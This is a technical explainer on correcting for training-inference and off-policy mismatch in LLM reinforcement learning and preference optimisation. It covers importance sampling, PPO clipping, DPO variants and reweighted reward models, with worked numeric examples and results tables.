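Li, Zhou and Lan tested the two kinds of mismatch separately in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026). They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each run had 40 steps, and each step used 64 puzzles with eight responses per puzzle.

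One sampler used 8-bit numbers, which creates a numerical discrepancy. A second kept its original weights for all 40 steps, which creates a policy lag. A third did both. The table gives the 0.6-billion-parameter model's final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The model started at 8.2%, and on-policy training raised its accuracy to 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
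|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no clip | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| PPO, clip measured from the start of the batch | 26.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Importance sampling (token ratio capped at 2) | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Importance sampling with centring | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Score centring, a method by Marek and Ryabinin, stops a uniform advantage from moving the policy when the samples come from a different model. The gradients of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens average to zero when weighted by the model's own probabilities, so giving every token the same advantage changes nothing. The average is no longer zero when the gradients are weighted by the sampler's probabilities, so score centring subtracts it.

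That was enough for the 8-bit sampler, because its discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout. The bias it causes is about the same at each step and doesn't compound. Policy lag does compound, because the trainer's updates create the lag, the lag biases the next update, and the biased update increases the lag further. With the stale sampler, the lag grew by two orders of magnitude.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that numerical mismatch stays constant during training. It reports that the mismatch depends on the weights training has reached, and that smaller updates suppress it. Forty steps may be too few to show this, so assuming a constant discrepancy is safer for short runs than for long ones.

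Importance sampling interrupts the feedback only while the ratios stay close together. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size (ESS) of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11, just as the policy began to diverge from on-policy training. By step 30, the KL divergence between the policy and its on-policy counterpart was 152 times what Li, Zhou and Lan measured between two independent on-policy runs. The final accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training and 33.4% before training.

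If the log-ratios had followed a bell curve with the same average, the ESS would have fallen to one half at step 14. It fell sooner because a few tokens had very large ratios, so it is better to calculate the ESS from the ratios than from the average lag. This ESS is measured over tokens, not whole responses. If every token in a 100-token response had an independent ratio with an ESS of one half, the ESS of the sequence weights would be about 10⁻³⁰. By the time the token ESS falls to one half, the full-sequence weights have therefore long been useless, and even the token correction is failing.

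Copying the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the ESS fell below one half raised the final accuracy to 36.6%, although one of the three runs still collapsed. Li, Zhou and Lan's method, which combines this copying with centring for the numerical discrepancy and a clipped ratio for the lag, reached 51.9% and needed only one copy per run. However, it took 113 seconds per step, about twice as long as importance sampling, partly because of an inefficiency in their code. A copy took at most 1.5 seconds, so frequent copying is the faster remedy in a system like theirs.

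The failure at step 11 doesn't happen in every setup. In a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model and the same stale sampler, importance sampling ended at 51.0%, compared with 55.3% for on-policy training. Neither the number of steps nor the size of the model predicts when the ratios will spread, so the ratios themselves need to be monitored.

### A clip and a KL that miss the problem

The PPO result is 0.0% because Li, Zhou and Lan computed the ratios against the trainer's weights at the start of each batch. At the first update, the current policy is identical to this reference, so every ratio is exactly one, even if the sampler is 30 steps behind. Later ratios reflect only changes made within the batch.

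Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer has since reduced it to 0.05, and the token's advantage is negative. If the current batch lowers the probability to 0.045, the ratio to its value at the start of the batch is 0.9, and clipping still lets the trainer lower it again. The ratio to the sampler's probability is only 0.09, so clipping on that ratio would have dropped the token much earlier.

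In their experiment, PPO with this clip drifted at least as far from on-policy training as PPO without one. PPO had coped with stale samples in earlier experiments by Marek and Ryabinin, and Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference to the reference policy. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested the sampler's weights as the reference only within their combined method, so they did not isolate the effect of that choice. The choice of reference matters in practice because a common recipe recalculates the "old" probabilities with the training program. If the trainer has updated its weights since the samples were generated and uses the current ones for this calculation, the reference will be wrong.

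An engineer who calculates KL divergence on the sampler's text can also miss a training failure. Li, Zhou and Lan ran their combined method without copying any weights to the sampler. Two of the three runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell below their starting accuracy and gave answers of about 26 tokens. But the KL divergence, which compares next-token probabilities after text the sampler wrote, stayed at the level of normal variation between runs.

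The policy had changed on responses that the sampler never produced. For example, if the trainer now often opens with a phrase that the sampler uses once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 512 sampler responses has only a 5% chance of including it, so the KL divergence measured on that batch would usually contain no information about what the trainer writes after the phrase. This is support mismatch again, and no weight on the sampler's responses can correct it.

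The trainer's own responses did reveal the collapses. Li, Zhou and Lan calculated how much of these responses' KL divergence from the initial model came from tokens with a probability below 0.001 under that model. The share was at most 14% before the collapses and about 90% when they happened. Occasionally generating a few hundred responses from the current policy is therefore a better safeguard than computing another statistic on the stale ones.

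### Removing the correction or removing the clip

Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested which use of the ratio r keeps GRPO training stable: weighting the gradient or deciding when to clip. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown for 300 steps, with two updates per batch. When they kept the clip but set the weight r in the gradient to one, stability hardly changed and the reward improved only slightly less. When they kept the weight but removed the clip, training became unstable.

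Removing the weight was also harmless in GSPO and in two other GRPO variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Removing the clip was sometimes harmless too. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, finished with a reward of 0.74 with both, 0.71 without the weight and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang, Kim and colleagues think Dr. GRPO needs the clip less because its updates are smaller.

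Their on-policy experiment is the strongest evidence that the stability doesn't come from correction. With one update per batch, every ratio in GRPO is one, so the samples need no correction, apart from any numerical discrepancy, and the clip never acts. The model improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps. A small penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy did not prevent the collapse.

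One proposed method replaces the clip with a limit that needs no ratio. It skips any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15 under the current policy, or a typical token probability above about 0.86. The same change in probability causes a larger KL divergence for a near-certain token than for an uncertain one. The method remained stable in on-policy training and with 16 updates per batch, where it finished with a reward of 0.76, against 0.66 for GRPO. Its developers still expect it to fail if the samples are stale enough.

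In *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also set every ratio in GRPO to one, this time on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Final accuracy was comparable and training was smoother. They argue that because every token in a response shares one advantage, the ratio mainly sets the size of each token's update. In a good response, a token whose probability has risen gets a larger update, while one whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a ninth of the normal update. They reverse this weighting for good responses and report better results than with GRPO.

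The ratio can still be a correction when every token shares the same advantage, because the importance-sampling identity holds for any quantity. But if reversing the ratio improves training, accurate correction can't have been very important in that setting. The average ratio for a response was about 1.0004, so there was little to correct.

### When the two findings are compatible

Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed the importance weight but kept a limit on how far the policy could move. When Li, Zhou and Lan trained without a correction, they had no clip either. The gap between 0.2% and 20.9% under stale weights therefore doesn't show what the importance weight would add to a working limit. The missing experiment would use a stale sampler and a clip measured from the sampler's weights, once with the importance weight in the gradient and once without.

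The amount of mismatch also differed. Leaving out the importance weight creates a bias equal to the average of (1 − r) · A · (gradient of the log-probability), which is tiny when the ratios r are near one. The age of the samples is a poor guide to the size of this bias. Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained without correction on samples up to 15 updates old. Li, Zhou and Lan also tried a system that copied the model weights after every step, where the samples were less than three updates old on average. Accuracy still fell to zero without a correction or a clip, while importance sampling reached 52.9%, against 56.8% on-policy. The two groups used different optimisers and learning rates, so an update could move the policy much further in one experiment than in the other.

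*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes the same trade-off. The largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the interval between synchronisations, so doubling the interval roughly halves that rate. The paper warns that a lower rate may only postpone the collapse, which a short test run would not reveal.

The weight r can also limit the step, because it is a token's current probability divided by its old one and so weakens the push on the token as its probability falls. If a token with a negative advantage has fallen to a tenth of its old probability, the weight reduces the next push to a tenth. Without the weight, the push on the log-probability doesn't weaken in this way. In the stale runs of Li, Zhou and Lan, score centring, which uses no ratio, had lowered the log-probabilities of tokens with negative advantages by an average of 0.66 nats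 at step 20, and those of tokens with positive advantages by only 0.37. Under importance sampling, the two groups had moved equally. When the policy is learning to avoid a token, the weight both corrects the sampling and limits the step. These aims conflict for tokens it is learning to prefer, because the weight increases the push as the probability rises and only the clip stops it.

When each batch gets only a few small updates and the sampler is closely synchronised, the ratio is mostly useful for deciding when to stop, and an engineer can probably leave it out of the gradient. When the sampler lags by many or large updates, the weight makes a useful correction, but only while the ratios remain close together. The *training inference mismatch* settings in swift let an engineer log the KL divergence, χ², ESS and share of clipped samples without applying any correction, which is an easy way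 to find out which situation a run is in. The denominator should be the probability recorded when the sampler chose the token, since a ratio measured against the policy at the start of the batch will look normal in both situations.

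## Learning from preference data that another model produced

Developers often train a model on comparisons between responses that other models wrote. For example, *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the UltraFeedback dataset with about 63,000 pairs of responses from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. A preference dataset stays the same while the policy moves away from it, whereas in reinforcement learning the sampler replaces stale samples every few updates.

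Three distributions matter here: the policy being trained (p), the frozen reference policy (q), and the distribution that the compared responses came from (d). Much of the theory assumes that d equals q, which is false for UltraFeedback.

### How DPO turns a reward into a log-ratio

As explained earlier, direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward with β log(p(y)/q(y)) plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If ℓ(y) stands for log(p(y)/q(y)), the loss for one comparison is

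−log σ(β · [ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected)])

Training adjusts p to lower the average loss. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows that minimizing this loss estimates a ratio by logistic regression, the same method used to train a classifier on two sets of samples. Other ratio estimators, such as KLIEP, give different losses for the same data.

Researchers initially described DPO as equivalent to reinforcement learning on a reward model. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the equivalence requires β · ℓ(y) to match the true reward, up to a constant, for every possible response. Training on a dataset can at best make β · ℓ(y) accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

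### A better loss with a rarer answer

When training starts, p equals q, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training moves the log-ratios to −2 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one. The difference is 4, so the loss falls to −log σ(0.4) = 0.513, but the chosen answer is now e⁻² = 0.135 times as likely as at the start. Log-ratios of +0.5 and −3.5 would give the same loss but make the chosen answer 1.65 times as likely as at the start.

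The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, and the loss function doesn't depend on which ones. Both policies in this table have log-ratios of −2 and −6.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.30 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Rejected answer | 0.30 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Other ordinary answers | 0.40 | 0.959 | 0 |
| An answer the reference gives once in a million | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.959 |
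| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| KL divergence from the reference, in nats | 0 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

Policy B nearly always gives an answer that nobody has compared with any other answer. An engineer who watches only the loss can't tell policy B from policy A.

In a real dataset, the exact text of a long response already has a tiny probability, so lowering it frees almost no probability for other responses. The shift still matters because a network that makes one response less likely usually makes similar responses less likely too.

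DPO is supposed to include a KL penalty, so it may seem odd that policy B escapes it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around the starting point to find the penalty. With ρ for the difference between the two log-ratios, the DPO loss is approximately

0.693 − (β/2) · (average of ρ) + (β²/8) · (average of ρ²)

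The middle term rewards the policy for separating chosen from rejected answers, and the last term restrains it. If the pairs came from the current policy, following the gradient of the last term would reduce KL(p ‖ q). With pairs from the reference policy, this holds only while p is close to q. Once p moves further away, the last term still limits how unevenly the probabilities of the responses in the data change, but it doesn't stop them all from falling together.

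The chosen answer's probability should sometimes fall. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the data compare only the first two. In an example of this kind, Song and colleagues assume that the reward depends linearly on known features of the answer. Training on the first two answers can then be enough to identify the third as better still. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives the third answer 99% of the time, and the probability of the second, which was the chosen answer, falls from 0.33 to 0.011.

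They also simulated 100 answers described by 16 features, with 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred answers less likely and the best answer, which was not in the data, more likely. When they removed the features, so that comparisons revealed nothing about other answers, DPO still moved probability to answers outside the data, including bad ones. The log-probabilities of chosen answers look similar in the two cases, so someone has to read what the trained model writes to tell which one applies.

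### What the data have to cover

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail badly even if its implicit reward is almost perfect on the data. Their example has three answers, and the reference model produces only the first two. If β = 0.1 and the policy's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both, each one's probability is e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 times its ideal value. The remaining 9.5% can go to the third answer, and because the reference model never produces it, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite.

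A standard language model gives every text some probability, so its KL divergence is finite but can still be very large. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) makes the related point that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated wherever the reference probability is small.

The condition that rules out such failures is global coverage, which means that no policy under consideration has a ratio p(y)/q(y) above some constant C. The reason is the importance-weighting identity. If e(y) is the error in the learned reward, then

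Σ p(y) e(y)² = Σ q(y) w(y) e(y)² ≤ C · Σ q(y) e(y)²

so a small error on the reference's responses implies a small error on the policy's. Song and colleagues show that global coverage is sufficient for DPO and that DPO has no guarantee without it. Taken literally, no language model satisfies the condition with a useful C. If the reference gives some response a log-probability of −400, a policy that always writes that response has a ratio of e⁴⁰⁰. Offline training therefore depends on the network generalising from the answers in the data to the rest.

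Reinforcement learning on a reward model needs less coverage. If the reward always lies between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, so the data only have to cover policies within that limit. But with R = 1 and β = 0.1 the limit is 20 nats, and a policy can have huge importance weights at a much smaller divergence. In the earlier example of the coding model that began to write insecure programs, the KL divergence was 0.83 nats and the largest weight was 10,000.

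In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) conclude that the KL penalty is too weak and propose adding a chi-squared penalty. They measure a policy's coverage by averaging p/q over the policy's own responses. This average equals 1 + χ² and is about 1,000 for the insecure coding model. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty on that model is 0.083 reward points, while a chi-squared penalty of (β/2)χ² is about 50 points.

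Solving for the reward under both penalties changes the DPO loss only by replacing β log w with β(w + log w), where w is p(y)/q(y). Suppose one response has a ratio of 1 and another should have a reward one point higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal ratio for the better response is 22,000 under DPO and 8.8 under the new method, χPO. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared against, rather than the policy they cover worst. They take this as evidence that over-optimisation, in which a model gets worse as training continues, is partly caused by the algorithms and not just by missing data.

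The extra term matters mainly when ratios are large. In the example with log-ratios of −2 and −6, the χPO loss falls to 0.508, almost the same as for DPO. So the new loss doesn't directly stop chosen answers from becoming rarer, and engineers still need to check whether they do. The guarantee also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. For more general preferences, which may be circular, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee.

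Song and colleagues took a more direct approach, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no labels. In summarising Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had a win rate of 44.4%, as judged by GPT-4, and a KL divergence of 69 nats. HyPO reached 50.5% at 49 nats. HyPO still did worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model, so better control of the KL divergence accounts for only part of the gap.

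### Weighting pairs by the current policy

Other methods keep the old pairs and change how much each one counts. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), from Zhou and colleagues, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the current policy's probabilities for the two responses. They justify this by imagining a training set built by sampling pairs of responses from the current policy and keeping only those with a label in the dataset. Each labelled pair would appear in that set in proportion to p(chosen) · p(rejected).

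The argument ignores how the pairs got into the dataset. A pair already appears there in proportion to d(chosen) · d(rejected), so the correct weight divides by that product. Suppose the other model wrote long answers 80% of the time and short ones 20%, and the current policy writes each half the time. The correct weight for a single answer is 0.625 if it is long and 2.5 if it is short. If all long answers are equally likely, and so are all short ones, WPO's weights depend on the number of different answers of each kind, not on the 80:20 split. Leaving out d is harmless only if the other model was equally likely to write every response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds that WPO is not a correct off-policy correction, but reports that WPO consistently improved on DPO.

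The weight used in practice is even further from an importance weight. Because the probability of a long response is tiny, Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, Σ p(v)² over the vocabulary. If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the only two possible tokens, that average is 0.68, and the tokens contribute factors of 1.18 and 0.29. The result measures how typical a response is of the current policy. The weights are treated as constants during training, because otherwise training could reduce the loss just by making the pairs less probable.

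AlpacaEval 2 uses an automatic judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. After correction for the judge's preference for long answers, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate of 20.6% with DPO and 24.4% with WPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had 28.2% with DPO and 33.8% with WPO. These are averages over five runs. The difference is several times the variation between runs for Llama, but less clear for Mistral.

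Weighting only by the rejected response worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting only by the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. A correction for the sampling would treat the two responses alike, so the gain probably comes from something else. It may come from reducing wasted or harmful updates that lower the probability of text the policy would never write anyway.

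WPO has the practical advantage of not needing d. Nobody outside OpenAI can look up the probability that GPT-4 gave to a response in UltraFeedback, so outsiders can't compute the correct weight for much of that dataset.

### Weighting pairs by the ratio to the reference

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the pairs and use the importance weight that follows from this. Their method, IS-DAAs, multiplies the loss for each pair by

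w(chosen) · w(rejected), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

The weight is a product because each pair has two sampled responses. If q wrote both responses and gives nonzero probability to every response p could write, the weighted loss is equal on average to the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. The squared term then acts as a KL penalty again. In an example with four possible actions, the gradient of the weighted term pointed in nearly the same direction as the true KL gradient, no matter how weak the penalty was. The unweighted gradient could point in the opposite direction.

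With real responses, the variance is far too high for this to work exactly. If p and q differ by 0.01 nats per token, a pair of 500-token responses has the same weight distribution as the 1,000-token response in the earlier example, for which 1 + χ² is about 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight. In their summarisation tests, a cap of e¹ ≈ 2.7 gave the best win rate, about 92%.

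The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, fine-tuned separately on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and on UltraFeedback. The dialogue columns give win rates against the dataset's chosen responses. RPO is DPO with ordinary training on the chosen responses added.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
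| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DAAs | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

IS-DAAs gives modest gains over DPO. Its advantage was clearer in summarisation with a very weak penalty (β = 0.01), where most methods peaked after training on 30–40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DAAs kept its performance, and χPO was the only other method that avoided over-optimisation.

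IS-DAAs probably doesn't succeed by estimating the loss on fresh pairs. In the summarisation test with the weak penalty, the policy settled about 30 nats from the reference. At that distance, importance weighting would need about e³⁰, or ten trillion, samples for single responses and far more for pairs. The weights on UltraFeedback also have the wrong denominator, because other models wrote those responses.

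A simpler explanation is that the weights stop the training. The pair with log-ratios of −2 and −6 gets a weight of e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003, so it contributes almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, and they describe the effect as a form of early stopping. If the reference model wrote the responses, an average far below one is a sign, as discussed earlier, that much of the policy's probability is on responses the sample doesn't cover. It is sensible for IS-DAAs to give the old pairs less weight, but doing so cannot teach the policy anything about the new responses.

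*Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to decide where to collect new preference labels. The network takes the policy's DPO score on an old pair and returns a weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is low, the current policy is more likely to write new responses to the pair's prompt, which a reward model then ranks. The weight also sets how much the old pair's loss counts in training relative to the new pair's. The method outperformed the alternatives tested with 42% less labelling of new responses. However, the new labels depend on the reward model, which may be unreliable on responses unlike those it was trained on.

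### Fitting the ratio of good to bad responses

Some datasets contain single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. Let p⁺ be the distribution of good responses and p⁻ that of bad ones. Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), by Higuchi and Suzuki, aims to turn the policy into p⁺ without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the reference is a mixture of the two,

q(y) = α p⁺(y) + (1 − α) p⁻(y)

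where α is the share of the reference's responses that people consider good. Rearranging gives

p⁻(y)/p⁺(y) = [q(y)/p⁺(y) − α] / (1 − α)

so DDRO puts the policy in place of p⁺ on the right and fits the result to the labelled data. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, explain why this is unstable. A bad response may be one that p⁺ almost never produces, and then the ratio is enormous. DDRO controls the resulting jumps in training by transforming the loss, but the proof that the policy converges to p⁺ no longer applies to the transformed loss.

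Takahashi and colleagues fit p⁺/q instead, a relative ratio of the kind used to stabilise classifier-based estimates. Since q contains α p⁺, this ratio can never exceed 1/α. They model it as p/q, and with ℓ = log(p/q) as before, the losses are

good response: (1 + α) log(1 + e^ℓ) − ℓ

bad response: (1 − α) log(1 + e^ℓ)

The first loss is lowest when p/q equals 1/α, so training stops raising the probability of a good response once the ratio reaches that value. The factor multiplying each response's gradient also has fixed limits, which prevents a few responses from dominating an update.

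Each response has its own loss here, so the policy can't lower its loss by reducing a good response's probability more slowly than a bad one's. With α = 0.5, log-ratios of −2 for a good response and −6 for a bad one raise the total loss from 1.39 to 2.19, whereas they lowered the DPO loss. The target is also much closer to the reference than policies trained with DPO often are. No response is more than 1/α times as likely under p⁺ as under q, so the KL divergence of p⁺ from q is at most log(1/α), or 0.69 nats for α = 0.5.

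The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates after training on 15,732 single responses derived from UltraFeedback. KTO is an earlier method for good-or-bad labels.

| Model | KTO | DDRO | Relative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 7.9% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 9.9% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.3% | 15.7% | 17.3% |

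On a second dataset, which paired a good response with a bad one for every prompt, the relative ratio did about as well as DDRO. DPO, which could use the pairs, was clearly better for the Qwen models (12.4% against 8.8% for the larger one) but not for the Llama models.

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that α actually varies from prompt to prompt. A more basic problem arises when another model wrote the responses, because the mixture of good and bad responses is then d, not q. Minimizing the loss fits p/q to p⁺/d, so the resulting policy is not p⁺, however much data there is. The method still worked on UltraFeedback, but the convergence proof doesn't explain why.

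### Safety labels as part of the ratio

The most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful, so training on helpfulness alone can teach a model to give it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, subtract a penalty C from the reward of any unsafe response. For two responses a and b, the ideal policy then satisfies

p(a)/p(b) = [q(a)/q(b)] · [P(a preferred)/P(b preferred)]^(1/β) · e^(−C(s(a) − s(b))/β)

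where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The three factors are the reference's ratio, the odds that people find a more helpful, and a correction for safety. Suppose the reference gives both responses equally often, people find the unsafe one more helpful three times out of four, β is 1 and C is 5. The ratio of unsafe to safe is 3 · e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.02, so the safe response becomes about 50 times as likely as the unsafe one.

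Bregman safety optimisation (BSO) trains the policy to match this ratio, and the loss depends on which estimator is used. Using logistic regression gives the loss of SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety term had seemed arbitrary. A very large C would enforce safety most strictly, but the factor e^C makes training unstable. BSO therefore edits the data first and then trains with a moderate C. It swaps the labels if people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and drops the pair if both responses are unsafe.

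On two small models, BSO produced more helpful and more often harmless responses than SafeDPO and three other methods, as scored by a reward model and a cost model. On the smaller model, C = 30 worked best, and results got worse from 40 upwards. Giving much more weight to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response made both helpfulness and harmlessness fall sharply.

Dropping the pairs in which both responses are unsafe leaves nothing in the data that directly makes those responses rare, because the loss only compares the two responses in a pair. The argument for dropping them is that the ideal policy almost never gives either response, so their order is irrelevant. But the proof that BSO finds the ideal policy assumes data on every possible response. If the other model gave only unsafe answers to a prompt, the trained model has to learn from other prompts that it should refuse, so a developer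 should test such prompts separately.

### When users disagree

A mismatch between d and q also matters when different users want different things. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit from the policy the method produces, so 1 is perfect. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proved that the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially with k, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their preferences.

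In the construction behind that proof, the data cover all responses equally, but the reference gives one group of responses a total probability of only ε. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 1 nat can give that group a probability of at most 2/log(1/ε), which is 10% when ε is e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion). The KL limit therefore prevents the policy from giving those responses often, even if it is trained on plenty of comparisons that favour them.

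Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that this mismatch, rather than disagreement between users, causes the exponential growth. They study a version of the method that clips rewards. If the log-ratio between d and q is at most B, the distortion in a representative case grows in proportion to k · B, apart from logarithmic factors. If d and q are the same, it grows only in proportion to k, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can do.

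B is a logarithm, so a response that is a thousand times more common in the data than under the reference policy adds only 6.9 to it. But log-ratios add up over tokens, and B depends on the most extreme response, so B can be large when the data contains long responses from an unfamiliar model. A developer who is still collecting comparisons can avoid the problem by having the reference policy write the responses.

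## Retraining a reward model for the policy it now scores

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually fit a reward model to comparisons between the starting model's responses. As training changes the policy, the reward model scores responses that look less and less like its training data, and it makes more mistakes. This leads to what researchers call overoptimisation, where the scores keep rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls.

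*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, treats overoptimisation as covariate shift. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the response people prefer. Training the policy changes how often each input appears, but not which response people would pick. Their method, OCRM, therefore reweights the old comparisons to represent the current policy and retrains the reward model on them, without new labels.

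### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Suppose summaries come in three lengths, and the reward model can learn only a fixed bonus for each step up in length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the starting model's summaries | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Share of the trained policy's summaries | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Importance weight | 1/12 | 1 | 12 |

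With unlimited comparisons from the starting model, the best-fitting length bonus is 1.28 per step, because most of those comparisons are between short and medium summaries, where longer is better. The reward model then gives long summaries the highest score, and the policy learns to write them. With unlimited comparisons from the trained policy, the best-fitting bonus is −0.33, because most pairs compare medium and long summaries. Applying importance weights to the starting model's comparisons would also give −0.33.

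The corrected reward model now wrongly ranks short summaries first, so it is useful only while the policy mostly chooses between medium and long ones. A reward model with a separate score for each length wouldn't need importance weights, because it would learn scores of 0, 2 and 1 for short, medium and long summaries (up to a constant) from either set of comparisons.

### The method step by step

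Let q be the starting model and p the current policy. As in IS-DAAs, the weight of a comparison between responses a and b is a product of two ratios:

w(a, b) = [p(a)/q(a)] · [p(b)/q(b)]

The probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer a to b are the same under both models, so they cancel. In the example, a medium–long pair has a weight of 12, a short–long pair has 1, and a short–medium pair has 1/12. Training the reward model minimises the average of w(a, b) times the usual loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

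Multiplying two ratios makes the weights much more uneven. In the example, 1 + χ² is 7.6 for single summaries but 57 for pairs, so 57 old comparisons are worth about as much as a single new one.

In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. Since this would take far too much computation, OCRM works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the old comparisons with equal weights.
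2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 of its own responses.
3. Calculate each old comparison's weight under the policy as it now stands, and retrain the reward model with those weights.
4. Reset PPO's optimiser and its value network, which predicts rewards, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting model.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The reason for moving the KL penalty is that the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

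The raw weights would be far too uneven to use, so Ackermann and colleagues take a relative ratio, which can't exceed 10, and flatten it by raising it to the power 0.001. No comparison can then weigh even 0.5% more than the standard weight of 1. A pair that has become e⁶⁰ times less likely than it was under the starting model still gets a weight of about 0.94, so the effective sample size stays close to 100% of the data however far the policy has moved.

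If we ignore the relative ratio, these flattened weights correspond to a policy proportional to q^0.999 · p^0.001, which is almost identical to the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the power of 0.001 approximates a geometric mean over tokens, but a geometric mean over a 106-token response would require a power of 1/106, or about 0.01.

### Summaries and chatbot answers

The experiments used a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 278,496 pairs of responses from each starting model and judged how often the final policy's response beat a reference response from the dataset. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests.

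The table gives these win rates in percent. WPO is the weighted version of DPO described earlier. RLP-SPG samples new responses from the policy and labels them automatically. The 6.9-billion-parameter model used GRPO instead of PPO.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chatbot, Pythia 1B | Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
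| Starting model | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO or GRPO | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

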